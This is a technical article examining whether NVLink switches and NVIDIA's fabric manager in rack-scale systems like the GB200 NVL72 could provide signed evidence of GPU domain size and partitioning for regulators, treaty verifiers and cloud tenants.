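# NVLink switches and fabric managers as witnesses of rack-scale GPU domains

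## The 72-GPU rack and the idea of a switch as witness

NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 is a rack-sized computer for training and running large AI models. Dedicated switches connect its 72 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in modern AI, so that each GPU can read and write the others' memory. The links are called NVLink, and the *GB200 NVL Partition User Guide* (NVIDIA, 2025) defines an NVLink domain as the set of nodes that can communicate over them. The rack's operator can give the whole domain to one job or divide it into isolated partitions for several customers.

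An operator can look up a domain's size and partitions in its own management software, but these facts are hard for outsiders to check. Some proposals for governing AI through its hardware depend on them, because the number of tightly connected chips affects what sort of model a machine can train or serve. The switches are an obvious place to look for evidence because they sit between the GPUs, but it is less clear whether an outsider would have any reason to believe that evidence.

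### Why models need many GPUs, and two networks

A language model is a very large collection of numbers called parameters, and a GPU computes quickly only with numbers that are in its own memory or within fast reach. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters fills 1,000 gigabytes (GB). NVIDIA lists 288 GB of memory for the Rubin GPU, the chip in its newest rack, so four of them could hold the model, with little room left for the working memory that users' conversations need. Adding GPUs can also make the model run faster, but only if the chips spend little time waiting for each other. NVIDIA wrote when introducing the GB200 that the largest problems need many GPUs working in parallel, with high bandwidth and short delays between them.

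The amount of data GPUs exchange depends on how engineers split the work among them. In tensor parallelism, each GPU holds a slice of every layer, and the GPUs must combine their partial results before the next layer can start, so they exchange data many times for each token (a word or piece of a word) the model produces. Expert parallelism suits models built from many specialised sub-networks, or experts, of which each token uses only a few. The experts sit on different GPUs, so each token's data must travel to the GPUs that hold its experts and back. Data parallelism requires less frequent exchanges because each group of GPUs trains its own full copy of the model on different text, and the groups only have to average their corrections once per training step.

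AI clusters have two kinds of network. A scale-up network connects accelerators (GPUs and similar chips) inside one tightly coupled system, and a scale-out network connects many such systems into a larger cluster. These definitions come from *scale up vs scale out*, a glossary entry by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis. NVLink is a scale-up network. InfiniBand and Ethernet are used for scale-out, where they connect far more machines but give each accelerator much less bandwidth. Tensor and expert parallelism benefit most from staying inside the scale-up network.

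Each GPU in a GB200 rack has 18 times as much bandwidth over NVLink as over the scale-out network. It can send 900 GB per second over NVLink and receive as much at the same time, according to SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B*. Its connection to the scale-out network is one 400-gigabit network card, which carries 50 GB per second each way. Moving one gigabyte takes about one millisecond over NVLink and 20 milliseconds over the scale-out network.

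SemiAnalysis also measured the benefit of the larger NVLink domain by running DeepSeek R1, an open-weight Chinese model, on the GB200 rack and on ordinary B200 servers, in which NVLink joins only eight GPUs. With each user receiving 125 tokens per second, a GPU in the rack produced 4,130 tokens per second in total, 4.4 times the 941 produced by a GPU in the servers. The chips are closely related, but in the rack the model's experts could spread over as many as 32 GPUs without leaving NVLink, whereas the servers were limited to eight unless they sent the traffic over Ethernet. The rack's advantage was smaller at other speeds.

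The gap between NVLink and other network bandwidth may also be narrowing. For the Vera Rubin NVL72, the successor to the GB200 rack and now in full production, NVIDIA lists 3 terabytes per second of NVLink bandwidth per GPU and 0.45 of other networking. If the two figures count traffic in the same way, the ratio has fallen from eighteen to about seven. This matters when the size of an NVLink domain is used as a proxy for how powerful a machine is.

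### Inside the rack

An NVL72 rack holds 18 compute trays and nine switch trays, all flat units that slide in from the front. A presentation at Hot Chips (2025), a chip-design conference, shows the switch trays in the middle of the rack, with ten compute trays on one side and eight on the other.

NVIDIA's *Hardware* page for the DGX GB200, the company's own version of the rack, lists four Blackwell GPUs and two Grace CPUs in each compute tray, for a total of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. The GPUs do the heavy arithmetic, while the CPUs run the operating system and send work to the GPUs. Each tray runs its own copy of the operating system, so in software terms the rack is 18 separate computers, and NVLink makes them usable as one. Each tray also has four network cards for the scale-out network and two more for storage and management.

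Each switch tray contains two NVSwitch chips, which forward NVLink traffic between GPUs, and a small management computer with its own operating system. The tray also has a baseboard management controller, a separate small processor through which administrators can reach the tray for recovery and attestation. The rack has eight power shelves and a liquid cooling system to support a load of about 120 kilowatts, and two small Ethernet switches connect the management ports.

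Copper cable cartridges at the back of the rack connect the compute trays to the switch trays. No NVLink runs directly from one GPU to another. *Leveraging high-speed, rack-scale GPU interconnect with NVIDIA GB200 NVL72*, an article by the cloud company Nebius, states that every GPU connects to an NVSwitch outside its own tray. Every NVLink from a GPU therefore ends in one of the nine switch trays, and the idea of using these trays as witnesses depends on that.

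The fabric manager is a service that runs on a switch tray. At start-up, it discovers the GPUs and switches and sets up the routes between them. It makes up the control plane together with two other programs, the NVLink subnet manager and the NMX-Controller. Administrators use the control plane to divide the domain into partitions.

Larger installations use several of these racks. NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* describes a standard unit of eight racks, or 576 GPUs, connected by InfiniBand, so the NVLink switches carry none of the traffic between racks. The customer owns and manages the hardware in that design, so the party whose claims an outsider might want to check also controls the switches.

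### How one device attests

Attestation is signed evidence about a device's identity and state that a party who does not control the device can check. Its usual purpose is commercial. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on confidential computing (hardware that protects a customer's data even from the machine's owner), lists what a dishonest provider could do without attestation: run the customer's workload unencrypted while claiming otherwise, alter the code before loading it, or run another program disguised as the right one. A remote customer could not tell any of these from honest service.

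*RFC 9334* sets out the Internet Engineering Task Force's general architecture for remote attestation. An attester produces evidence, a verifier appraises it, and a relying party acts on the result. The verifier and the relying party can be the same organisation. The device's manufacturer usually vouches for its signing key and publishes reference values, which are the measurements that a device in good order should yield. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* explains that the company does both for its networking chips.

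A measurement here is a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a piece of firmware or a group of settings. Any change to the firmware gives a different string. The device signs with a private key that never leaves it, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot produce one.

*EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure outlined below for a single NVIDIA Hopper GPU, the generation before Blackwell.

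1. The verifier sends the GPU a nonce, a random number that nobody could have predicted.
2. The GPU puts the nonce and its measurements into a report and signs the report with its attestation key. The GPU generated this key when it started up, and a permanent identity key inside the chip has signed the public half.
3. The verifier follows the chain of certificates from the attestation key through the identity key to NVIDIA, and asks an online NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of them.
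4. With the attestation key established as genuine, the verifier checks the signature on the report and confirms that the nonce is the one it sent.
5. The report identifies the GPU's driver and firmware. The verifier fetches NVIDIA's reference values for those versions and compares the hashes one by one. If every measurement matches, it takes the GPU to be in the expected state.

The nonce prevents replay. Without it, an operator could record a good report, load different firmware and then send the old report.

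A successful check supports a fairly narrow claim. NVIDIA describes it as cryptographic proof that the GPU is genuine and runs authentic NVIDIA firmware, and on Hopper it also shows that confidential mode is on. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a device's state can change immediately after it produces its evidence. They add that the measurements may be much older than the signature, since a device may take them at start-up and sign them days later. The nonce dates only the signature, not the measurements.

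The claim also depends on the signing key staying secret. Birkholz and colleagues note that physical possession of a device allows a number of attacks, so a verifier may reasonably trust a machine on its own premises and distrust the same model on someone else's. The claim depends on NVIDIA as well, which issues both the certificates and the reference values, and outsiders have limited means of checking its work. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of the GPUs' confidential mode, concludes that the proprietary design and the lack of public specifications hinder comprehensive verification.

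The report does not give the GPU's physical location, which *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) tries to establish by other means. Matching firmware hashes do not show whether the GPU is training a model, or which one. None of the five steps counts the other GPUs in the rack.

### From one GPU to its neighbours

Suppose an operator tells a regulator that it runs eight GPUs as one system, and provides eight valid reports. The regulator knows that eight genuine chips exist, but they could be in eight different buildings, or in one rack with 64 others whose reports the operator has withheld. Reports from individual GPUs set a lower bound on how many the operator has, while a regulator worried about large systems mostly wants an upper bound. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) raises this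 problem of selective reporting, in which a developer can leave out some of its activity unless an auditor knows how the cluster was put together and which devices belong to it.

A switch is better placed to show how many GPUs there are and what connects them, because it has a fixed set of ports with a device at the far end of each live link, and it cannot forward traffic without some record of which port leads where. If a switch signed that record, it could serve as a witness, meaning a component whose signed evidence supports a claim about other components. The switches' reports would complement the GPUs' own reports, which would establish that the chips are genuine.

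*RFC 9334* describes a composite device, such as a large router with several slots, in which every slot produces evidence about itself and a main slot, the lead attester, collects the evidence and passes it to the verifier. The lead attester also generates evidence about the layout of the whole device. In an NVL72, the natural lead attester would be a switch tray. The RFC assigns these roles but doesn't specify what a statement about layout must contain or how the lead attester can confirm that it is true. According to NVIDIA, a GB200 switch tray signs hashes of its own firmware and boot software, which are evidence about the tray itself rather than the layout of the rack.

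Operators can see the layout. NVIDIA's *Running AI Workloads on Rack-Scale Supercomputers* describes two identifiers that the system software reports for each GPU: a cluster UUID, shared by all GPUs in the same NVL72 rack, and a clique ID, which marks the partition. Scheduling programs use them to decide where a job should run. The article mentions no signature on either identifier, and a regulator who received a list of them would be relying on the operator's word. O'Gara and colleagues have a similar worry about management software in general. It gives a friendly operator rich information about a cluster, but they doubt that anyone could make it binding without making it easy to tamper with.

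They also note a weakness of switches, which only receive information about the devices directly connected to them. This limit seems tolerable within a single rack, where the GPUs connect directly to the switches. It matters much more for a cluster of eight racks, where the traffic between racks never passes through an NVSwitch.

A regulator, or an auditor working for one, would want such a witness to show how many accelerators took part in a training run, to check what the developer reports about its computing. A treaty verifier would want much the same from a less cooperative party. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) calls the operator of a cluster the prover and the auditor the verifier, and compares possible AI agreements with the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the START arms treaties. States might agree to keep chips in small pods, with fast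 links inside each pod and only slow ones leading out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses this option and proposes physical checks: random inspections, security cameras, and monitoring of the supply chain for cables and other network equipment. Signed evidence from the switches might spare inspectors some of that work. Inspectors could try to tap the links instead, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) judges that taps on NVLink or NVSwitch would be very difficult to introduce.

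A cloud customer, or tenant, has a smaller concern, which is whether its partition contains exactly the GPUs it rented. Its data already has some protection. On Blackwell systems with several GPUs, the confidential mode encrypts NVLink traffic, and the GPUs release their session keys only after a remote party has checked the CPU and GPU evidence together, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes. Encryption keeps other tenants from reading the data, but it does not show the tenant which GPUs the operator has put in its partition.

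The first question for all these parties is whether the fact is worth knowing. NVIDIA is helping to build an installation in Japan with 27,500 Rubin GPUs. If it consists of NVL72 racks, it will have about 380 of them, each with the same 72 GPUs, and an inspector may learn little from having that number reported for every rack. The second question is whether a switch could prove the fact to someone who distrusts the operator, when the operator owns the switch and controls the fabric manager.

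## What counts as the size of an NVLink domain

An inspector who asks how large an NVLink domain is can get four different correct answers for the same rack. The design maximum is the number of GPUs that the slots, switches and wiring allow. The installed count is the number of GPUs in the rack, with or without power. The healthy count includes only GPUs that the control plane has discovered and whose NVLinks work. The connected group is the largest set of GPUs that can currently read and write each other's memory over NVLink.

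Suppose an operator takes two of the 18 compute trays out of an NVL72 for repair. The design maximum is still 72, but the installed count falls to 64. One of the remaining GPUs has a broken link to a switch, which leaves a healthy count of 63. The operator has put 32 of the healthy GPUs in one customer's partition and 31 in another's, so the largest connected group is 32.

NVIDIA defines a domain as the set of nodes that can communicate over NVLink, but this definition does not settle which number to use. GPUs in different partitions cannot communicate, yet NVIDIA states in its partition guide that a partition does not become a separate domain. "Can" must therefore mean that the wiring permits communication and the administrator could allow it. The domain in the example is then larger than either customer's share, though it is unclear whether it includes a broken or switched-off GPU.

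The numbers also change at different speeds, so any statement of size needs a timestamp. The design maximum is fixed for the life of the hardware, while the installed count changes whenever a technician moves a tray. The healthy count drops for a few seconds each time a GPU resets, and an administrator can set up a new partition in a few seconds.

### What the control plane counts

Administrators can get some of these numbers from the control plane with a GetDomainProperties request, which returns the software's expected maximum numbers of compute nodes, GPUs per node, switches and links in the domain. For an NVL72, the design maximum is 72 GPUs, in 18 nodes of four. Because these values are expected maximums, they do not show how many trays are present.

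A second request, GetGpuInfoList, returns an entry for each GPU with its location, health, partition and a 64-bit identifier (UID) that NVIDIA assigns during manufacture. The healthy count is the number of entries marked healthy. A GPU that is not yet visible on the network appears with unknown health and a UID of zero. This suggests that an empty slot and a tray without power would look the same, so an inspector who wants the installed count probably has to open the rack or query each tray separately.

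The number of GPUs in each partition is the figure an administrator sees most readily, but it is easy to misread. At start-up, the control plane creates a default partition so that all GPUs in the domain can communicate. NVIDIA's guide prints two sample outputs for this partition, one listing 64 GPUs and the other 36, although a reader would expect 72 from an NVL72. Both samples mark the partition as healthy.

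NVIDIA doesn't explain the samples, and several situations would produce them. The GPU locations in the first sample show four GPUs per tray, so 64 GPUs fill 16 trays. The other two trays might be absent or switched off. Their GPUs might also have been discovered too late to join the default partition, which in its usual mode stops adding newly discovered GPUs once an administrator creates, changes or deletes any partition. The second sample could come from a half-filled NVL72 or from the NVL36, a smaller version of the rack with 36 GPUs.

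A partition's count can also be too high. When a technician pulls out a compute tray, its GPUs stay in the partition's record with their health set to "no NVLink", and the partition still counts as healthy. A failed GPU also stays in the record until an administrator removes it. Conversely, if an operator turns off the default partition, 72 healthy GPUs start up unable to communicate over NVLink.

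### The 1,296 links of an NVL72

The wiring is a firmer basis for the design maximum. Each Blackwell GPU has 18 NVLinks, so 72 GPUs have 72 × 18 = 1,296 links. Each link ends at a switch port, so a full rack needs at least as many switch ports.

The rack's switches have exactly 1,296 NVLink ports. NVIDIA's introduction to the GB200 gives 144 ports for each switch tray, and nine trays make 1,296. Converge Digest lists 72 ports for each Blackwell NVSwitch chip, which gives the same total for the rack's 18 chips. The speeds also match. Each chip carries 7.2 TB per second, or 100 GB per second per port, counting both directions. At that rate, a GPU's 18 links carry 1,800 GB per second in total, or 900 GB per second each way.

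In the regular wiring, each GPU runs one link to each of the 18 switch chips. Every chip therefore has one port for each of the 72 GPUs, and any GPU can reach any other through a single chip. NVIDIA says that in a single-rack GB200 system, the failure of one switch makes every GPU lose its NVLink connectivity, as one would expect if every GPU depends on every switch.

S switch chips with P ports each can serve at most S × P ÷ L GPUs with L links each. The NVL72 has 18 switch chips with 72 ports each, and each GPU has 18 links, so the limit is 18 × 72 ÷ 18 = 72 GPUs. A 73rd GPU would need 18 more ports, and the rack has none left.

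The bound holds only if every GPU uses all its links, so a verifier who counts switch ports also needs to know how many links each GPU uses. In theory, someone could attach 144 GPUs to the same 18 chips using nine links per GPU. The GPUs would form four groups of 36, and each of the six pairs of groups would have three chips of its own. Each chip would then serve 72 GPUs, and any two GPUs would share at least three chips. This is an unlikely way to cheat, because the machine would need different cables, room for another 18 trays and control software that accepted the layout, and many pairs of GPUs would have a much slower direct path.

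### Domains that cross racks

NVIDIA calls a link between a GPU and a switch an access link, and a link between two switches a trunk link. A full NVL72 has only access links, which occupy all its switch ports and leave none for connecting the rack to another.

The NVL36x2 is a single domain of 72 GPUs in two racks. Each rack has half as many GPUs as an NVL72, which leaves switch ports free for trunk links between the racks. NVIDIA lists two versions, one with nine four-GPU compute trays per rack and one with 18 two-GPU trays, and both keep nine switch trays per rack. The 36 GPUs in a rack need 36 × 18 = 648 access links. If each switch tray has 144 ports, as in an NVL72, another 648 ports are free for trunk links, just enough for all the GPUs in one rack to communicate with the other rack at full speed.

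This makes the rack an unreliable unit for counting. An inspector who finds 36 GPUs in a rack could be looking at a complete domain, or at half of one if trunk cables connect the rack to the one next door.

A broken trunk link can change the healthy count in a way that depends on a software setting. The control plane looks first for a spare link. If it finds none, it follows the mode that the administrator chose for the partition:

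- In full-bandwidth mode, it excludes some GPUs from NVLink so that the rest can keep their full speed. The number it excludes is proportional to the number of links lost.
- In adaptive-bandwidth mode, it keeps every GPU and lets them communicate more slowly.
- In the mode that requires user action, it marks the whole partition unhealthy, and traffic between the racks will probably fail until someone repairs or frees a link.

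So the same broken cable can leave a few GPUs missing, none missing, or a partition that does not work across the racks. A verifier would have to know the setting to interpret the number.

Trunk links could also take a domain well past 72 GPUs. When NVIDIA announced the GB200, it said NVLink could connect up to 576 GPUs in a single domain. The SuperPOD also has 576 GPUs, but they form eight separate domains of 72.

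In a developer-forum thread about the announcement *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 Delivers Trillion-Parameter LLM Training and Real-Time Inference*, NVIDIA suggested that a true 576-GPU domain could use a second layer of switches, with some ports on the first layer serving as uplinks. A reader replied that 72 GPUs would then seem to need 18 switch trays instead of nine. That is correct if every GPU is to keep its full speed between racks, because 1,296 access links and as many uplinks require 2,592 ports, or 18 trays of 144. NVIDIA promised a reference design closer to shipping, but its July 2025 partition guide lists only the NVL72 and the NVL36x2. Even "design maximum" is ambiguous, since it can mean the limit of NVLink technology or of a particular product.

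### Which wiring errors the control plane detects

In a two-rack domain, trunk cables may connect a switch tray only to the tray in the same slot of the other rack. The sockets on each tray form two groups, numbered 1 to 9 and 10 to 18, and each cable must run between sockets of the same group.

If a cable breaks any of these rules, the control plane reports miswired trunk ports and enters a degraded state. It marks all partitions as unhealthy and rejects requests to create partitions or change which GPUs they contain. The fabric manager keeps monitoring the connections and restores these functions after someone corrects the wiring.

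Other errors concern whole racks, which NVIDIA calls chassis. The control plane reports an error if an expected chassis is missing, if it detects an extra one, or if two have the same serial number. It also reports an error if the topology file, which describes the expected layout, is incorrect. In each case, it will not start looking for GPUs and switches until an administrator fixes the problem.

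An inspector who suspects that a domain is larger than the operator admits cannot rely on the additional-chassis error, because the control plane checks the machine against a configuration that the operator supplies. NVIDIA's guide describes a state in which the software waits for the user to supply the topology and the mapping of chassis numbers. The error flags a chassis that is not in the operator's configuration, so an operator who wanted a two-rack domain could configure one and get no error. The checks are good at catching a technician's mistakes, but the configuration they use may differ from what the operator told a regulator.

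The control plane reads a chassis serial number from an EEPROM, an electrically erasable memory chip that keeps its data without power, on the cable cartridge. The number identifies a part of the cabling, not the GPUs or the switch chips. If an operator replaced the cartridge, the same 72 GPUs would presumably appear under a new number. If someone copied one rack's number to another, the duplicate check would catch it only when both racks belonged to the same domain. NVIDIA may protect the chip against rewriting, but its partition guide describes no such protection and no signature on the number.

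### One GPU or two

All these counts require an agreed definition of a GPU. A Blackwell GPU is a package of two dies, which are separate pieces of silicon. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA Blackwell and 5th gen NVLink advance AI to trillion parameter LLMs* describes a 10-terabyte-per-second link that joins them into "a single, unified GPU". This link has more than five times the NVLink bandwidth of the whole package, so software can reasonably treat the pair as one device.

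When NVIDIA presented the Vera Rubin rack in March 2025, it called the machine NVL144, after its 144 GPU dies. By January 2026 it was calling the same rack NVL72, after its 72 GPU packages. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) quotes Dion Harris, a senior director at NVIDIA, as saying the company was "just being consistent" with its practice for Blackwell. A law that applied to domains of more than 100 GPUs without defining "GPU" might have covered the rack in March 2025 but not in January 2026.

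The package is a better unit than the die for a topology claim. A GB200 compute tray has four packages and eight dies, and the control plane lists four GPUs, each with its own UID. The NVLinks also belong to the package as a whole. A workable definition would count every accelerator that has its own set of NVLinks, including chips from other companies.

The count alone is a poor measure of computing power. NVIDIA rates the Rubin GPU at five times the Blackwell GPU's speed for running AI models in a compact number format called NVFP4, although both packages contain two dies. A regulator who cares about speed would need to know the GPU model as well as the count.

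### Domain sizes in late 2026

NVIDIA's product page for NVLink lists domains of eight or 72 GPUs for both Blackwell and Rubin. The table below counts packages and includes older servers, smaller Rubin systems and the rack NVIDIA has announced for Rubin Ultra, the next version of Rubin.

| System | GPUs in one domain | What joins them |
|---|---|---|
| DGX-2 and HGX-2 | 16 | Switch chips on two baseboards, with trunk links between the boards |
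| HGX A100 | 8, or 16 with two baseboards | Six switch chips on each baseboard |
| HGX H100 | 8 | Four switch chips |
| HGX B200 and B300 | 8 | Two switch chips |
| GB200 NVL72 | 72 | Nine switch trays in one rack |
| GB200 NVL36x2 | 72 | 18 switch trays in two racks, with trunk links |
| Vera Rubin NVL4 | 4 | An NVLink bridge |
| HGX Rubin NVL8 | 8 | NVLink switching inside the server |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | Nine switch trays in one rack |
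| Kyber NVL144 (announced) | 144 | NVLink 7 in one rack |

The eight-GPU servers are the simplest case because the whole domain sits on one circuit board, the baseboard. On a B200 board, each GPU has nine links to each of two 72-port switch chips (NVIDIA 2019, last revised September 2026). With 18 links each, the eight GPUs use all 144 ports, leaving none for a ninth GPU or a second board. NVIDIA confirms that NVLink cannot connect two of these boards, and the same is true of the H100 generation.

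The size of the domain is harder to determine in older servers. The DGX-2 joined two boards of eight GPUs into a 16-GPU system, and its successor with A100 chips also supported such a connection. A verifier who counts eight GPUs on an A100 board therefore has to check for trunk links to a second board. The number of links per GPU can also vary within a generation. NVIDIA warns that the number is different on the A800, a variant of the A100, so a verifier who relies on link counts needs to know the exact product.

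Among the Rubin systems, the NVL4 is the difficult case because it appears to have no switch that could serve as a witness. NVIDIA's June 2026 datasheet describes four GPUs connected by an NVLink bridge, which makes the NVL4 a small NVLink domain, but it doesn't mention a switch chip.

The Vera Rubin NVL72 is the largest system on the list that NVIDIA ships today. It has 72 GPUs, like its predecessor, but twice as many links, with 36 per GPU and 2,592 in all. The number of switch ports again matches the number of links. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* gives each of the nine switch trays a bandwidth of 28.8 terabytes per second. The datasheet lists 3.6 terabytes per second for each GPU, or 0.1 per link, so each tray has 288 ports and the nine trays have 2,592. The number 1,296 also appears in NVIDIA's specifications for this rack, but there it is the total number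 of NVIDIA and memory chips, not links.

According to Harris, the new rack can keep running while a technician removes a switch tray or while some trays are missing. If each GPU spreads its links evenly over the nine trays, removing one tray leaves every GPU with 32 of its 36 links. The domain still has 72 GPUs but fewer working ports than the full design, so a shortfall in ports is no longer good evidence of a smaller domain.

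The Kyber rack would double the domain to 144 Rubin Ultra GPUs, but its release date is in dispute. NVIDIA planned it for 2027. SemiAnalysis estimates that it will come more than a year late, according to The News International's *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until 2028* (2026). James (2026), in *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*, links the delay to problems with the midplane, a large circuit board inside the rack, and adds that NVIDIA has dropped a stopgap design after customers objected. ServerNews' *NVIDIA откладывает выпуск стоек Kyber на год и отказывается от архитектуры NVL72×2* (2026) identifies that design as the NVL72×2. Li (2026), in *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline*, reported that NVIDIA denied the delay and said its plans had not changed. A few days after the denial, NVIDIA's chief executive,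 Jensen Huang, promised "giant amounts" of Vera Rubin but did not address the rumours about Kyber, as Shilov (2026) noted in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*.

The names of these machines don't reliably indicate their size. NVL144 once referred to the Vera Rubin rack with 72 packages, and it now refers to a Kyber rack with 144. NVL576 was the forum's name for a GB200 domain of 576 packages, but NVIDIA also used it for the Kyber rack, where the number matches the total dies in 144 four-die packages. That count is also out of date if Schilling (2026) is right in *Probleme beim Packaging* that NVIDIA has cancelled the four-die version of Rubin Ultra. A machine named Kyber doesn't necessarily have a larger domain either. On December 1, 2026, NVIDIA and SpaceX announced Kyber Galaxy, a design for data centres in orbit, which 杨 (2026) reports in *英伟达在华盛顿GTC发布多项突破*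 connects 72 Rubin GPUs.

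## How the fabric manager divides a domain

The wiring of an NVL72 limits the domain to 72 GPUs. The control plane divides those GPUs by writing settings into them and the switches, so an administrator can split the rack into two groups of 36 without changing any cables. An outsider who wants to know how an operator has divided a domain must therefore rely on this software or find a way to read the settings directly.

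### The programs and where they run

The fabric manager and the NVLink subnet manager split the work of routing. The fabric manager sets up routes on the GPUs, monitors the links for errors, and carries out requests to change partitions. The subnet manager fills in the switches' routing tables, which determine which port a switch uses to forward each piece of traffic. According to NVIDIA, the subnet manager comes from its InfiniBand switches and arrived with the fourth generation of NVSwitch, which shares part of its design with those switches. In earlier generations, the fabric manager set the switch routes itself.

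The NMX-Controller is part of rack-scale systems. NVIDIA's *Cluster Management* describes it as an application that contains the subnet manager and the fabric manager and gives administrators an interface to them.

An eight-GPU server has no switch trays, so its fabric manager runs on the server's own processors. Where exactly it runs depends on whether the operator rents out the whole server or divides it into virtual machines (software environments that behave like separate computers).

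| System | Where the fabric manager runs | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-GPU server without virtual machines | The server's operating system | Whoever administers the server, possibly a tenant |
| Eight-GPU server, GPUs and switches passed to tenants | The tenant's virtual machine | The tenant |
| Eight-GPU server, shared switches | A virtual machine reserved for this purpose | The operator |
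| Eight-GPU server, virtual GPUs | The host system underneath the virtual machines | The operator |
| NVL72 | The CPU of one switch tray | The operator |

In an NVL72, the switch tray that runs the NMX-Controller is called the leader switch. NVIDIA's *High-Speed Fabric Management* shows the controller on the first switch tray of a rack. The other eight switch trays forward traffic but do not run the controller. This arrangement would help the leader switch serve as a witness, because a tenant whose programs run on the compute trays has no control over it. The operator, however, logs in to the leader switch as its administrator.

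### From power-on to a working partition

An NVL72 goes through roughly these steps before its GPUs can share memory:

1. The NMX-Controller starts on the leader switch. An administrator has to enable it once, and after that it restarts whenever the tray boots.
2. If the controller has the configuration it needs, the fabric manager begins to look for GPUs and switches.
3. The control plane sets up routes on the switches and GPUs. It also assigns addresses in the NVLink fabric, so that a program on one GPU can refer to memory on another.
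4. Unless the operator has turned off the default partition, each GPU joins it on discovery.
5. Each GPU receives a response from the fabric manager, and its fabric state changes from "in progress" to "completed".

Once the fabric manager has finished the initial setup, it accepts requests to create, change and delete partitions.

Partition keys, which NVIDIA calls Pkeys, isolate partitions from each other. The control plane associates each GPU with a key, and only GPUs with the same key can communicate. If GPUs 1 to 36 have one key and GPUs 37 to 72 have another, GPU 10 cannot read the memory of GPU 50, although both have a link to every switch chip in the rack.

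NVIDIA also promises that partitions do not share NVLinks. In a single rack, this follows from the wiring, because each access link belongs to one GPU and each GPU belongs to one partition at a time. The partitions do share switch chips, so their separation inside a chip depends on how the control plane configures it. In a two-rack domain, the control plane must also assign trunk links to the partitions that span both racks.

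It is less clear which component enforces the keys. The partition guide states that the control plane configures routing on both GPUs and switches, but it does not explain where the hardware compares keys. For shared switches in eight-GPU servers, NVIDIA does specify that activating a partition includes programming the switches to deny access to GPUs outside it. If the switch enforces the boundary, its settings are direct evidence of the partition, but if the GPUs enforce part of it, a verifier might need evidence from them as well.

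### Default and user partitions

The default partition of an NVL72 has the number 32766 and is meant to contain every GPU in the domain. An administrator who wants a different arrangement creates user partitions. Each can contain any selection of the domain's GPUs, from one to all 72, but cannot include GPUs from another domain. NVIDIA lists the same two kinds of partition for the GB300 NVL72, a later version of the rack.

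A user partition can also be empty. Administrators create empty partitions mainly to hold faulty compute trays while technicians repair them. If a verifier finds a partition of four GPUs, it could therefore belong to a small customer or hold a faulty tray.

NVIDIA's *NVLink Partition Management*, last updated in May 2026, shows how to divide a rack's 72 GPUs into two equal partitions. The administrator logs in to the leader switch, deletes the default partition and creates two empty ones. Adding each GPU to a partition takes a separate command, so a script issues all 72. The switch then lists two healthy partitions of 36 GPUs each. Another interface can move many GPUs in one request. Its sample requests run on the switch itself and include no password or certificate. Administrator access to the leader switch appears to be enough to repartition the whole rack.

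Many operators may never divide a domain. NVIDIA advises them to check first whether they need partitions, because the job scheduler and a service called IMEX often separate users well enough. IMEX runs on every compute tray and lets programs share GPU memory across trays, and the scheduler can limit it to the trays running one job. A rack that runs ten separate jobs can therefore have a single partition of 72 GPUs. The partition sets the maximum number of GPUs a job can connect over NVLink.

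Other operators may change partitions constantly. NVIDIA's *NVLink Partitioning* describes the NVIDIA Infra Controller, data-centre software that creates and changes partitions automatically. A tenant requests a "logical partition" and assigns its rented GPUs to it. Every 60 seconds by default, the software compares the tenants' requests with the existing partitions and corrects any difference. The same process removes a machine's GPUs from their partition when the tenant gives up the machine. A busy rack's partitions could change many times a day without the operator's staff deciding to change them.

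A logical partition can contain more than one NVLink partition. If a rack has no room for a tenant's next machine, the software creates a second NVLink partition in another rack and assigns both to the same logical partition. GPUs in the two racks cannot share memory. A logical partition of 100 GPUs must contain at least two NVLink partitions, since no GB200 domain holds more than 72 GPUs. A verifier who treated that logical partition as one connected group would overestimate the group's size.

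Eight-GPU servers with shared switches allow much less variety, because the operator chooses from a list of predefined partitions. In an example from Kubernetes' *Fabric Manager partitioning*, documentation for a widely used open-source scheduler, one GPU belongs to partition 1 (eight GPUs), partition 2 (four), partition 4 (two) and partition 8 (that GPU alone). The full list probably has 15 partitions: one of eight GPUs, two of four, four of two and eight of one. If each larger partition consists of two smaller ones, there are only 26 ways to divide all eight GPUs among active partitions. A verifier would only have to learn which of the 26 applied, whereas an NVL72 has no such short list.

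### Partitions of slots and partitions of chips

An administrator can identify the GPUs in a partition by location or by UID. A location-based partition lists places in the domain by chassis, slot, host and GPU number, while a UID-based partition lists the chips' factory-assigned UIDs. One partition cannot mix the two.

The choice makes no visible difference until someone moves hardware. Suppose a user partition has 36 GPUs in nine compute trays, and a technician replaces a faulty tray in slot 5, tray A, with a spare, tray B.

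If the partition is location-based, tray B's four GPUs replace tray A's. The record lists the same 36 locations with four new UIDs, and all the GPUs are healthy. If the partition is UID-based, it still lists tray A's four GPUs, now without a valid location and marked "no NVLink". Tray B's GPUs stay outside the partition until an administrator adds them. The control plane rates the partition as healthy in both cases, although it has 36 working GPUs in the first case and 32 in the second.

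NVIDIA describes what happens to the record in several such cases:

| What the technician does | Location-based partition | UID-based partition |
|---|---|---|
| Removes tray A and leaves the slot empty | Keeps tray A's UIDs at the old slot, marked "no NVLink" | Keeps tray A's UIDs at the old slot, marked "no NVLink" |
| Puts tray B in tray A's slot | Lists tray B's UIDs, marked healthy | Keeps tray A's UIDs without a location, marked "no NVLink" |
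| Moves tray A to a slot outside any partition | Loses tray A's GPUs | Keeps tray A's GPUs and lists their new slot |
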